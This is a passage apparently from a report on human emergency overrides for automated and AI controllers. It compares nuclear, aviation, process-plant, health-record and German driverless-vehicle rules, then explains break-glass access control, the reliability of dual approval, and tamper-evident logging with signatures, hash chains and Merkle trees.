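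Process plants have to decide more in advance. A safety instrumented function is an automatic protection, such as a sensor and valve that stop the flow when pressure gets too high. Staff sometimes have to bypass one to test or repair it. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these functions, allows the process to continue during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. This rule offers little protection if operators improvise a bypass, as they did before the 2008 explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant.

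For US health records, the HIPAA Security Rule of 2003 put emergency access and most of its safeguards into one section, 45 CFR 164.312. The section requires hospitals and other covered organisations to have a procedure for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency, give each user a unique name or number, verify people's identities, and record and examine activity in their systems. It leaves the scope of emergency access largely to the organisation and does not require a second person's approval. Like the Porto system, it governs access to information rather than commands to equipment.

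### Germany's technical supervisor

German law allows vehicles to drive on public roads without a driver, within approved areas, if a person can intervene from elsewhere. The rules are in the Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (StVG, 1909), as amended in May 2026. Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and release driving manoeuvres. A company or a computer program therefore cannot be the supervisor. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly.

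If a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must enter a "minimal-risk condition" by stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It then proposes manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data for judging the situation. Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess the proposal and release the manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety. The vehicle then carries it out. The supervisor's release thus appears to permit a departure from the normal rules that the vehicle may not make by itself.

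The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre when some other problem prevents the vehicle from coping alone. The vehicle must check the instruction and, if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, reject it and enter the minimal-risk condition. Unlike the operator in the Northfield example, who could overrule her controller, a German supervisor cannot force a vehicle into a manoeuvre that it recognises as dangerous. This is a useful limit on mistaken or malicious commands, but it works only as well as the vehicle perceives its surroundings, and poor perception may be why the vehicle needed help.

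Stopping the vehicle is easier, because the supervisor or any passenger can deactivate the autonomous driving function at any time. The law evidently does not require them to prove who they are first. After deactivation, the vehicle brings itself to the minimal-risk condition. The supervisor must deactivate the function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers immediately once the vehicle is in that condition.

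Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the implementing ordinance, restricts the vehicles to a mapped operating area approved by an authority. The vehicle's keeper (the *Halter*, such as a bus company) must prove that the vehicle can be deactivated and manoeuvres can be released there at all times. The application must include the supervisor's certificate of conduct and extracts from the registers of driving licences and driver fitness, so the authority can vet the supervisor before the first journey.

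### What the German record contains

Section 1g of the StVG requires the keeper to store thirteen kinds of data when the vehicle operates:

1. vehicle identification number
2. position
3. number and times of uses, and of activations and deactivations of the autonomous driving function
4. number and times of releases of alternative manoeuvres
5. system monitoring data, including the software version
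6. environmental and weather conditions
7. network parameters, such as transmission delay and available bandwidth
8. names and condition of the safety systems switched on or off, and what triggered them
9. acceleration, forwards and sideways
10. speed
11. status of the lights
12. power supply
13. commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside

Four events trigger storage: an intervention by the technical supervisor, a conflict such as an accident or near-accident, an unplanned lane change or swerve, and a disruption to operations. It isn't entirely clear how the two lists fit together, because a keeper who stores data only during these events cannot count every activation, which item 3 requires. A cautious keeper would log routine times throughout and store the full set for each of the four events.

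This duty is far more specific than the one in Article 12 of the EU AI Act. An investigator can learn when the supervisor released a manoeuvre, what command reached the vehicle, which software the vehicle was running and whether a slow connection delayed the command.

The thirteen items do not include the supervisor's name. Item 8 may show that a human rather than the vehicle triggered a safety system, and item 13 might include a user identifier if the company's software sends one, but section 1g does not require this. The Federal Motor Transport Authority and the authority that approves the operating area may collect the technical supervisor's first name, surname and proof of qualifications from the keeper, but only as far as their monitoring requires it.

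This power arguably obliges the keeper to know who was supervising each vehicle at any time, since the keeper might otherwise be unable to answer the authority. But a keeper could also answer with a list of qualified staff, so the StVG makes attribution possible without guaranteeing it. Suppose six supervisors look after thirty shuttles from one room, and one supervisor releases a manoeuvre at 14:07 that ends in a collision. The vehicle's record gives the time and the command, but the staff list only narrows the supervisor down to six people. Only a personal login at the desk, or a roster that assigns each shuttle to one person, would link the command to one of them.

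The StVG also has clearer rules for securing the connection than for verifying the person using it. The radio link must be secure against unauthorised intervention, and the vehicle must enter the minimal-risk condition if someone gains unauthorised access or the link fails. But a secure link does not show who is using it, so a colleague could sit down at a supervisor's unlocked desk and use the same link. The ordinance requires the manufacturer to submit an IT security plan, which the Federal Motor Transport Authority examines together with the Federal Office for Information Security. This plan would be a sensible place to require personal logins.

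The record covers the supervisor's judgement less fully. A supervisor's duty to release a manoeuvre depends partly on whether the vehicle's data allowed an assessment. Yet section 1g does not expressly require the keeper to store the images or other data that the supervisor saw, or the reason for the decision. The keeper must count the manoeuvres the supervisor released, but need not count proposals the supervisor rejected or ignored. An investigator may therefore struggle to tell a careful refusal from inattention, either of which could leave a vehicle standing in a dangerous place.

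Records from partly automated cars do not identify the driver either, as Hoeren points out in *§ 63a StVG und die Datenverarbeitung bei Kraftfahrzeugen*. Under section 63a of the StVG, the car stores the position and time when control passes between driver and system, when the system asks the driver to take over, and when a technical fault occurs, according to the motoring club ADAC's *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*. This record can settle whether a human or the software was in control, which matters to ADAC because it wants people to answer only for their own culpable behaviour. The name is usually easy to find by other means when there is one driver in the car, but it may not be in a control room with several supervisors.

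### Who can see the German data

The keeper stores the data and must hand them over when an authority needs them for its tasks. Section 1g does not require the keeper to report each intervention. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must delete its copy once it no longer needs the data, and no later than three years after the vehicle goes out of service. Anyone with a legal claim after an accident can also demand stored data from the keeper if they need them for the claim. This right covers the thirteen items but not the supervisor's name, which the StVG lists separately among the data for authorities. The omission may matter little for compensation, because the keeper is generally liable for damage the vehicle causes, whoever was supervising.

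A more serious weakness is that the company whose supervisor may have made a mistake also keeps the evidence. A statement submitted to the German Bundestag on the draft of section 1g proposed that a neutral body collect the data and pass them on in anonymous form, and that a sufficient sample of vehicles send data continuously rather than only when an authority requests them. Anonymous data would help researchers find dangerous patterns, but would not show who released a particular manoeuvre. A neutral body could serve both purposes if it also kept an identifiable version under restricted access.

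### Approval before the act and reporting after it

The table compares the rules as they apply to the person who intervenes.

| Rule | Trigger | Who may act | Scope | Approval before | Record or report after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y), 50.72 | Emergency; action immediately needed; no adequate lawful action apparent | The licensee, through its staff | Reasonable departure from licence conditions or technical specifications | Senior operator or someone of higher rank; one person is enough | Notice to the NRC within one hour for technical specifications; later event report |
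| US pilots, 14 CFR 91.3 | In-flight emergency that requires immediate action | Pilot in command | Any Part 91 rule, as far as the emergency requires | None | Written report if the authority asks |
| Process plants, IEC 61511 | Continued operation with a safety device in bypass | Staff under the plant's procedures | The bypassed device | Hazard analysis and compensating measures | Plant's own records |
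| US health records, 45 CFR 164.312 | Emergency, left undefined in the section | Users under the organisation's procedure | Necessary health information | None in the section | Activity records that the organisation must examine |
| German driverless vehicles, StVG 1d–1g | Vehicle proposes or requests a manoeuvre, or needs to stop | Technical supervisor; passengers may also stop the vehicle | One vehicle in an approved area; no manoeuvre that the vehicle finds dangerous | The supervisor approves the vehicle's proposal; no second person | Automatic storage; authorities may demand the data |

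Approval beforehand can prevent a bad action, but the nuclear rule does more to ensure that the person approving is senior enough than to ensure a second opinion. In Germany, the human supervisor approves manoeuvres that the automated vehicle proposes, and the vehicle checks any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. These checks catch different mistakes, because the supervisor may know that the police have closed a road, while the vehicle may detect a cyclist whom the supervisor cannot see on the screen.

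A report made after an action cannot stop it, but it involves someone outside the control of the operator's employer. Its value depends on the deadline and on who has to start the process. The NRC receives a report within an hour without having to ask. The German authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration have to ask, so they first need a reason to do so. Automatic storage improves the evidence but does not ensure that anyone reads it, so a company could collect thirteen kinds of data about a supervisor's poor decisions for years before anyone outside looked at them.

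The nuclear approach, which combines a quick decision on site with an early outside report, is the better model for an AI controller in an essential service, and the German list is a starting point for the record. The deadlines would have to fit the equipment. The Northfield operator suspended load shedding for 15 minutes, so a report after an hour would have come too late for anyone to question the suspension while it lasted. An alert would have had to go to someone outside the control room as soon as the supervisor approved the suspension.

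## Access-control theory: how dual control and break-glass work

An American reactor crew may take "reasonable action" in an emergency, and a senior operator decides what is reasonable. Access-control software must accept or refuse a command as soon as it arrives, so someone has to write its rules beforehand. Computer scientists have studied such rules since the 1970s, mostly for files and medical records on systems without AI. Many of their ideas also suit operator actions, but some assume that someone can repair any damage later, which is often untrue of physical equipment.

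### Least privilege and the second key

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under least privilege, every person and program has only the permissions its job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine after misuse. Under separation of privilege, a mechanism needs two keys to open. If different people hold the keys, one person's mistake or dishonesty is not enough to open it. Dual control gives the keys to two people, but the principle also allows separate programs or organisations to hold them.

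Separation of duty divides a job into stages and gives them to different people, so that the employee who orders goods does not also approve the payment. It is closely associated with Clark and Wilson's 1987 model of commercial security. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) explains that this model was mainly meant to keep data correct, whereas military systems mainly kept it secret. In the model, users change data only through "well-formed transactions", procedures that an administrator has certified to leave the data in a valid state. An operator would therefore change a controller's limit through a command that rejects impossible values, and could not edit the file directly.

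Saltzer and Schroeder also anticipated dual control and break-glass. They imagined a member of a finance department who falls ill, leaving a budget file that nobody else may open. Letting managers change any access list below them would solve the problem, but nothing would stop them from abusing this power. As a check, they proposed a "prescript", a rule that applies whenever someone uses the higher authority. It might record the person's identity, delay the change by a day, or hold it until a second person attempts the same change. Recording the identity is a simple form of break-glass, and waiting for a second person is dual control.

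### Why fixed permissions fail in emergencies

An administrator who writes an access list has to predict who will need what. Povey gives the example of an employee who arrives early to print an urgent proposal and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. The employee could repair them but has no permission, and the administrator is away. Unix, the operating system he was writing about, has tools that let ordinary users run selected administrator commands, but the administrator would have had to select the command in advance. He argues that security systems rarely account for the risk of refusing access. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, similarly argue that too little access amounts to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs, while too much makes breaches more likely.

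Wrongly refusing access is more dangerous when a system controls physical equipment than when it only stores files. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing access unless a rule permits it, partly because users soon notice a wrongful refusal and somebody can correct it. This is a good argument for a budget file, but it is weaker for a valve. An operator who is wrongly refused permission to close the valve also notices at once, but the tank may overflow before anyone corrects the permission.

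One solution is for the system to detect the emergency and grant permissions itself. *A Fault-Tolerant Emergency-Aware Access Control Scheme for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2012) describes such a scheme for computers that monitor and control physical equipment, with a hospital as the case study. When the software detects an emergency, it gives suitable staff a temporary emergency role and notifies them, without waiting for a request. Each permission has a time limit.

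The software scores each possible sequence of response actions by multiplying the probabilities that its steps succeed, then chooses the sequence with the highest score. For example, a sequence of two steps with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72, so it ranks above a single step with a probability of 0.7. A sequence scores zero if it would take longer than the emergency allows.

This saves time, but a faulty sensor could give people powers they don't need. If the software finds no workable response and its fallback also fails, the scheme disables all services. That may be acceptable for an office network, but it is a poor default where lives depend on those services.

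### A third answer besides permit and deny

Role-based access control assigns permissions to jobs such as doctor or nurse, and the software either grants or denies each request. Ferreira and Chadwick, who helped design the Porto hospital's emergency path, later proposed BTG-RBAC, a model that adds a third response allowing an authorised user to break the glass.

In a general form, the rule needs two sets of commands. N(p) contains the commands that person p may normally give. E(p, s) contains the commands that p may give in situation s under the emergency policy. Once the system has verified who p is, it handles a command c as follows:

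- **Permit** if c is in N(p).
- **Permit subject to obligations** if c is not in N(p) but is in E(p, s), and p accepts the obligations.
- **Deny** in all other cases.

An obligation is something that must be done because someone uses a permission. Software can enforce some obligations by withholding the command until the operator gives a reason or a colleague approves. It cannot force anyone to carry out a careful review the next day. It could refuse further emergency permissions until the review is complete, but an operator may need one before then.

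The models differ most in what E(p, s) contains. Povey divides actions into legitimate ones, which the normal rules allow, dangerous ones, which the system must always block, and questionable ones in between. His "optimistic" approach permits the questionable actions and checks them afterwards. Ferreira and colleagues wanted "maximum freedom" of access combined with "maximum responsibility", but had not decided whether users in every role should be able to break the glass. BTG-RBAC offers the option only to users whom the policy authorises to break the glass. The BTG-RBAC approach is safer for equipment because a command that nobody has considered stays blocked.

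Povey's approach requires every questionable action to have a "compensating transaction", a prepared procedure that returns the data to a valid state. The system must verify the user and record enough information in an append-only log to reconstruct and reverse the action. Povey also assumes that most users behave well and rarely need such actions. His prototype for the Solaris operating system stored recovery information so that an administrator could undo changes to files.

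An administrator can restore a printer's settings, but nobody can undo a doctor's knowledge of a test result or recover water that customers have already drunk. Povey accepts that the risk of fraud justifies strict prior control in finance, and suggests that the optimistic approach may suit health care, where time is short. Even there, it suits changes to a patient's record better than doses of medicine, because a mistaken entry is easier to reverse. For an operator action, the designer has to consider what harm would remain after restoring the old setting.

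Brucker and Petritsch, in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, object that developers usually add break-glass to an existing system ad hoc, without integrating it into the access-control model or the software that enforces the model. For example, when someone uses an emergency password kept in a sealed envelope, the software treats this as an ordinary login by a powerful account, so it doesn't trigger a request for justification, an alert or a one-hour limit on the session.

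### An emergency grant from trigger to review

In a hypothetical waterworks, an AI controller sets the chlorine dose, up to a limit of 2 milligrams per litre. During a flood, the incoming water turns cloudy and the duty engineer wants to raise the limit to 3, which her normal role does not allow.

**Trigger.** In the Porto design, the emergency path opens when the normal rules refuse a request and the doctor gives a reason. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, published in March 2026, requires evidence instead. Medical devices send readings such as heart rate and blood oxygen, and the software uses them to detect emergencies such as a stroke or cardiac arrest. The waterworks could require a high reading from its cloudiness sensor. This would make it harder to invent an emergency, but a broken sensor would lock the engineer out. It would be better to let her continue without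 the reading and have the reviewer look at the case more closely.

**Authentication.** The engineer proves her identity with a personal card and PIN. Even if the permission belongs to a group such as "duty engineers", she should first identify herself as an individual. Saltzer and Schroeder describe this order, in which the system verifies the person and then checks whether that person belongs to the group. The check should also work when the central identity server is down, or the emergency path will fail along with the normal one.

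**Limited permission.** In the consent-based design, an outside authority signs a digital token that specifies the clinician, the patient, the permitted categories of records and how long the token is valid. The database returns only records in those categories. In a simulation with synthetic records and six kinds of emergency, the software withheld between 78% and 95.5% of the items. For trauma, the clinician received 110 of 500. Because the records were synthetic, the simulation could not test whether a clinician would have needed the withheld items. The engineer's token would cover one treatment plant, a limit of at most 3 milligrams and a period of 60 minutes.

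**Alert.** The software notifies someone outside the shift as soon as it grants the permission. Ferreira and colleagues planned a table of superiors and contact details for each department, and warned that it would be hard to maintain because hospital staff often change roles. The designer also has to decide what happens if the alert fails. Blocking the engineer would be dangerous, since the flood may have damaged the network. But if the software grants the full permission anyway, an intruder could cut the network and act unnoticed. A reasonable compromise is to store the alert, keep trying to send it, and grant a shorter permission in the meantime.

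**Expiry.** The permission has to end everywhere. Some computers save time by checking an access list once and then working from a copy of the result. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a later change to the list does not affect copies already in use. So if the chlorine controller checks the engineer's token only when she logs in, her session may continue after the 60 minutes. The chlorine limit also needs its own expiry, but an automatic return to 2 milligrams could be harmful if the water is still cloudy. The software should warn the engineer beforehand and let her apply for an extension.

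An engineer who takes a password from a sealed envelope still knows it after the emergency, whereas a signed token stops working when it expires. Someone else should therefore set a new password and seal it before the organisation closes the case. Until then, the engineer has a standing privilege that nobody intended to give her.

**Review.** If an action was inappropriate, Povey suggests explaining the mistake to the user, punishing the user or withdrawing the permission involved. The review can also improve the rules. Wu, Lu and colleagues include a final phase in which the system evaluates the response and, if necessary, changes the plan for similar emergencies. If engineers justifiably raise the chlorine limit in every flood, the waterworks should make this a normal command with its own limits, which also reduces the number of alerts.

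### What a second approval costs

Suppose the engineer needs a colleague's approval and three colleagues may give it. Each answers in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that nobody answers is 0.1³ = 0.001, so at least one answers with probability 0.999. If the rule requires two colleagues, either exactly two or all three must answer:

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.243 + 0.729 = 0.972

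Requiring approval from a second colleague raises the number of failures from 1 to 28 in every 1,000 requests. An organisation that introduces dual control therefore has to state whether the requester counts as one of the two people. The deadline matters even more. If an emergency leaves so little time that each colleague has only a 0.5 probability of answering, the probability of getting the required approvals falls to 0.875 for one approval and 0.5 for two.

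These calculations assume independence, which a shared network breaks. Suppose all three colleagues receive requests over the same network, and it is down in 2% of emergencies. To keep each person's overall probability at 0.9, assume that each answers with probability 0.9 / 0.98, or about 0.918, when the network works. The probability of getting at least one answer is then:

0.98 × (1 − 0.082³) ≈ 0.979

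Each colleague is as reliable as before, but the request now fails about 21 times in 1,000 instead of once. Adding colleagues barely helps, because even a hundred could not raise the probability of success above 0.98. In the worst case, a network failure is the only reason anyone fails to answer, so either all three colleagues answer or none does, and having three is no better than having one.

The table also shows how much protection the approvals provide. Its last column assumes that an intruder controls the engineer's account and has a 0.05 probability of deceiving each colleague, again independently.

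| Approvals required from three colleagues | Obtained in time, independent | Obtained in time, shared network | Obtained by the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.143 |
| Two | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.007 |
| Three | 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.0001 |

If any one of three colleagues can approve, the engineer is more likely to get help, but an intruder also has three people to try. Requiring two approvals makes successful deception about twenty times less likely and reduces availability relatively little, at least if the deadline is generous. Requiring all three approvals fails too often to be usable in an emergency.

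A real flood would probably affect the colleagues in other ways too. Wu, Lu et al. take into account that one person cannot carry out several response actions at once. If all three colleagues are busy with pumps and burst pipes, they may miss the request even though the network works. A radio helps as a second channel only if it does not depend on the same power supply. An approver in the same room may be the most reliable arrangement.

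### When two approvers are really one

Dual control also needs independence to provide security. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for checking this. It is an August preprint from the Chinese security company Havenlon and has not been peer reviewed. The analyst chooses an action and lists every known way to bring it about, including software updates, account recovery, overrides and ways around the controls. The analyst then identifies the "trust domains" that each way requires. A trust domain is a part of the system under common control, such as all accounts that one administrator can reset. Finally, the analyst looks for the smallest groups of domains that can cause the action on their own.

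At the waterworks, the intended group is the engineer and an approver, and the rule requires both to raise the limit. But an administrator who can reset both their passwords can log in as each of them and raise it alone. A supplier who can install an update without anyone's consent can also raise it alone.

Wu, Wang and Zhang applied the method to a model of a Havenlon protocol. The normal procedure required five trust domains, but an alternative route that involved replacing a certificate required only three. Credentials must be replaced after many emergencies, so the organisation should protect the replacement process at least as well as the action itself. The method cannot guarantee that an analyst finds every hidden power, and the preprint does not establish whether anyone could bypass the controls in a deployed system. The method is still useful to apply before an organisation claims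 to have dual control.

### Standing privilege

The usual argument for standing privilege is that an approval system may fail in the same emergency that requires the privileged account. The availability calculation supports this concern, since a shared fault can block every approver at once. But an intruder who steals a permanently privileged account needs no further approval, and the account's owner may not notice the theft.

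*The Data Enclave Advantage*, an October 2025 white paper from AlienGiraffe AI, proposes replacing standing privilege with emergency accounts that can only request temporary permissions. The permissions expire automatically, and using such an account alerts the security team. The white paper contains no experiment and relies on known breaches. In its main example, an intruder entered Microsoft's systems through an old test account that had accumulated excessive permissions. That breach is good evidence against forgotten privileges, but the account was not a guarded, monitored and tested emergency account.

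Temporary permissions also leave some permanent power in place, because somebody has to administer the software that grants them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that one has to ask whether a person can open a file, and also whether that person can change the file's access list or change who may change it. An administrator who can rewrite the emergency policy has a standing privilege over everything the policy covers.

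Organisations can make this power smaller and harder to use secretly, but they probably cannot eliminate it. For most emergencies, a temporary permission whose scope was set in advance is better than a permanently powerful account. If an organisation keeps a complete bypass as a last resort, it should store the credential offline in a tamper-evident container. People outside the team that uses the credential should inspect the container regularly.

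### Approval before the act or review afterwards

Whether an action needs prior approval depends on how much harm the approval prevents and how much it causes by blocking people who are right. Let w be the share of requests that are wrong and c the share of those that an approver would stop. H is the harm from a wrong action that nobody can repair afterwards. Let u be the probability that approval does not arrive in time, and L the harm if a justified action is blocked. Prior approval is worthwhile if:

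w × c × H > (1 − w) × u × L

Suppose 5% of requests are wrong and an approver stops half of these. If any one of three independent colleagues can approve, u is 0.001, and prior approval is worthwhile if H is more than about 4% of L. With the shared network, u rises to about 0.0205, and H must exceed about 78% of L. A network fault that occurs in only 2% of emergencies can therefore reverse the decision. The formula leaves out the harm from waiting for an approval that does arrive, and organisations will rarely know w or c precisely for rare emergencies. But to use it, they have to state their assumptions about both kinds of harm.

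Reviewing an action afterwards is enough if most of the damage can be repaired, or if waiting would clearly be worse than a mistake. It also requires a reliable record and a real prospect that somebody will notice misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that record breaches instead of preventing them, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. If the damage would be severe and permanent and there is time to ask, the operator should get approval first. A later review is still useful in that case, because the approver had only the information available at the time.

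Stopping a system usually needs fewer approvals than loosening its limits. A stop normally takes the equipment to a state engineers have prepared and tested, so a mistaken stop tends to cause limited harm, while a delayed one may injure someone. Loosening a limit takes the equipment into conditions the limit was meant to prevent. Ending an exception should likewise need fewer approvals than granting one. For example, if two people must agree to a higher chlorine limit, either should be able to restore the old one alone.

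This does not hold for every command labelled "stop". Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient, and switching off the chlorine supply can make a town ill. The function that the Northfield operator "suspended" was a protection, so her command loosened a limit. Designers should classify a command by its effect on people's safety. An unnecessary stop can also be sabotage, so the system should record who gave the command even if it requires no approval. A restart may need two people.

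When a limit has to change before a colleague can answer, the organisation can divide the permission into two periods. The engineer might raise the chlorine limit alone for ten minutes, during which the software sends all three colleagues a request to approve an extension. If nobody answers in that time, the limit returns to 2 milligrams. If that return would be unsafe, the waterworks needs an approver on site instead.

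## Log theory: tying an action to a person and protecting the record

If the waterworks engineer raises the chlorine limit and people fall ill, investigators will find her name in a log entry. They may want to conclude from it that someone used her credential, that she was the one using it, that she intended the change, and that she is answerable for it. Evidence for one of these conclusions may not support the others. The methods for collecting and protecting such evidence come mostly from cryptography for systems without AI, such as electronic wallets and websites.

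### What a digital signature supports

The engineer's card holds a private key, a secret number that the card uses to compute a signature for each command. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the command, but can't use that key to produce a signature. If somebody later changes "3 milligrams" to "4 milligrams" in the record, the signature no longer fits. A matching signature is therefore strong evidence that someone used her key to sign exactly that command.

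Whether that person was the engineer depends on who else could use the card. It also depends on the office that issues certificates, which are files that link public keys to names, because that office could issue one in her name to somebody else. A signature is weak evidence of intention. Faulty or malicious software could display a limit of 3 while the card signs a limit of 4, or she might approve a request without reading it. Verifying the signature also doesn't establish whether she is answerable for the action, which depends on her authority, her training and what she could have known.

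| Claim | Support from a valid signature | What can break the link | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone used this credential | Strong, for the exact command | Broken cryptography | Card and certificate records |
| The named person used it | Only as good as her sole control of the key | Shared account, stolen key, unattended session, false certificate | PIN entry, door records, witnesses |
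| She intended the action | Weak | Misleading display, habit, pressure | Screen contents, stated reason, interview |
| She is answerable for it | None by itself | Orders from above, missing training | Procedures, employment rules, law |

NIST's AU-10 control requires non-repudiation, which systems usually provide through digital signatures. But signatures can't show which person acted through a shared account, because everyone who can use its key produces the same signature. The waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, had a similar problem in 2021, when staff shared a password for remote access.

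A stolen key also produces valid signatures. Many systems don't require a key for each command and instead accept a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever presents it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on the identities of AI agents, points out that such tokens don't prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Some newer protocols also require the sender to prove possession of a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. A dishonest operator can also excuse a bad override by reporting her card stolen afterward, so investigators need to know whether the report or the override came first.

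An unattended session can tie an action to the wrong person even if no credentials are stolen. If a colleague raises a limit at an engineer's console while she inspects a pump, software that signs every command with her session's key will record a valid signature from her. People in a control room need to see alarms, so it is better to leave the displays open and require the operator's card and PIN again for each override than to lock the screen automatically. The screen should show the target, the new value and the expiry just before the operator signs. The signature should cover all three, along with a number that the system accepts only once, so that nobody can record a valid command and send it again later.

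### Hash chains and keys that change

A signature protects one entry, but an administrator could still delete both the entry and its signature. Detecting the deletion requires linking the entries, usually with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to recover the data from the value or to find two different inputs with the same value.

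In a hash chain, each value depends on the current entry and on the value before it. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂, e₃ are the entries, the software computes:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

Changing e₁ also changes h₁, h₂ and h₃, so an auditor who wrote down h₃ last week can recompute the chain and notice the change. But if nobody outside has a copy of h₃, an administrator can change e₁, recompute all the later values and leave a chain with no visible fault.

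Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect old entries even on a computer that an intruder later controls. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. The computer that keeps the log, here the chlorine controller, starts by sharing a secret A₀ with a trusted server. For entry number j, it does the following:

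1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret Aⱼ and the entry's type, and encrypts the entry.
2. It hashes the encrypted entry together with its type and the previous chain value.
3. It uses Aⱼ to compute a message authentication code for the new chain value, a kind of checksum that nobody can produce without the secret.
4. It hashes Aⱼ to get the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁, and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

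Suppose an intruder takes over the controller after entry 57. He finds the secret for entry 58 and can compute those for 59 and 60, but he can't work backwards to the secret for 57. He can delete entries 50 to 57, but he can't write replacements that the trusted server would accept. The server holds A₀ and can compute every secret from it, so it detects the gap when it next receives the log. If the intruder cuts off the end of the log and pretends that the machine failed, the log will lack the closing entry that a properly finished log has.

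Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder controls the machine, he can make it log whatever he wants. Their method also cannot stop him from deleting entries. Preventing deletion would take hardware that can only add data, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Where a fast and reliable connection exists, they recommend sending every entry to the trusted server at once. Their method suits machines that are sometimes offline, and the designer has to decide how often those machines contact the server. If intrusions might happen once a minute, the machine needs to send its entries at least that often.

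The method also lacks non-repudiation, because the trusted server can compute every secret and whoever runs it could have forged the codes. If the utility runs the server and accuses the engineer, she can reasonably object that her employer could have written the entry. That objection fails if the entry contains a signature from her own card.

### A tree of eight entries

A hash chain is slow to check in a large log. To show that entry 3 is still part of a chain with a million entries, the organisation keeping the log has to supply the data for nearly a million later steps. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a tree of hashes instead. They assume that the organisation may be dishonest and that auditors regularly challenge it to prove that a particular entry is still present and that today's log extends the one the auditors saw before.

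Such a structure, called a Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs. For eight entries, the software first hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then computes:

- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆) and h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)
- h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)
- root = H(h₁₋₄, h₅₋₈)

The owner signs the root and gives it to the auditor. An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry belongs to the tree with that root. If entry 3 is the chlorine override, the auditor needs the entry and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. She hashes the entry to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to get h₁₋₄, and combines h₁₋₄ with h₅₋₈ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is the one the owner originally logged. The auditor doesn't have to see the other seven entries.

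Each hash in the proof doubles the number of entries that the calculation covers, from one to two, then four, then eight. A proof in a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A **consistency proof** shows that the owner has only added entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H(h₁₋₄, h₅₆), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and the owner sends her h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. She hashes the first two together to check the old root, then computes H(h₁₋₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)) to check the new one. If the owner had altered entry 2 in the meantime, h₁₋₄ would have changed, and no set of hashes would fit both roots.

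The tree is fast enough for a control room. In their benchmarks, Crosby and Wallach logged more than 1,750 events per second and answered more than 8,000 audits per second. The tree protects the record only if auditors check it, because otherwise its owner can rewrite everything. A utility could still keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to its insurer. Each log would pass every check on its own, so the regulator and insurer have to compare the roots they received.

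The best-known use of such trees is logging website certificates. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental specification that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2021, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs that let anyone check which certificates an authority has issued. They intend web browsers to eventually refuse certificates that are missing from the logs. A utility could similarly program its controller to refuse overrides that are missing from the log, but then a log failure would also block emergency overrides.

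Certificate Transparency partly solves this problem by letting a log issue a signed timestamp and the recipient demand an inclusion proof later. According to a July 2021 IETF draft, the delay lets clients proceed despite network trouble, and failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log has operated incorrectly. A controller could likewise accept the engineer's command with a signed timestamp and check a few minutes later whether the entry is in the tree.

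### False entries and missing ones

A tamper-evident log can contain only the actions that pass through it. When the operator in the second Northfield story edited the configuration file on the server, the emergency panel didn't record the change, and its log would still have passed every inclusion and consistency proof. The utility needs independent measurements to find such actions. If the controller reports its active settings every minute to a separate recorder, someone can compare them with the authorised overrides and investigate any mismatch.

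Cryptography can show that a record hasn't changed since the computer made it, but not that the record was correct. A hash chain also protects false entries, such as a broken sensor's report of clear water or a wrong user name attached by a programming error. Courts need to be especially careful about this, because the prosecutions of British sub-postmasters relied on accounting software that produced false shortfalls.

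The same applies to the operator's reason. An entry that reads "hospital on feeder 4" records what she typed, and a reviewer has to compare it with the cable technicians' call to check it. Even a false reason is useful to an investigator if nobody can delete it, because the operator can't replace it with a better story after seeing how the incident turned out.

### Clock errors and outages

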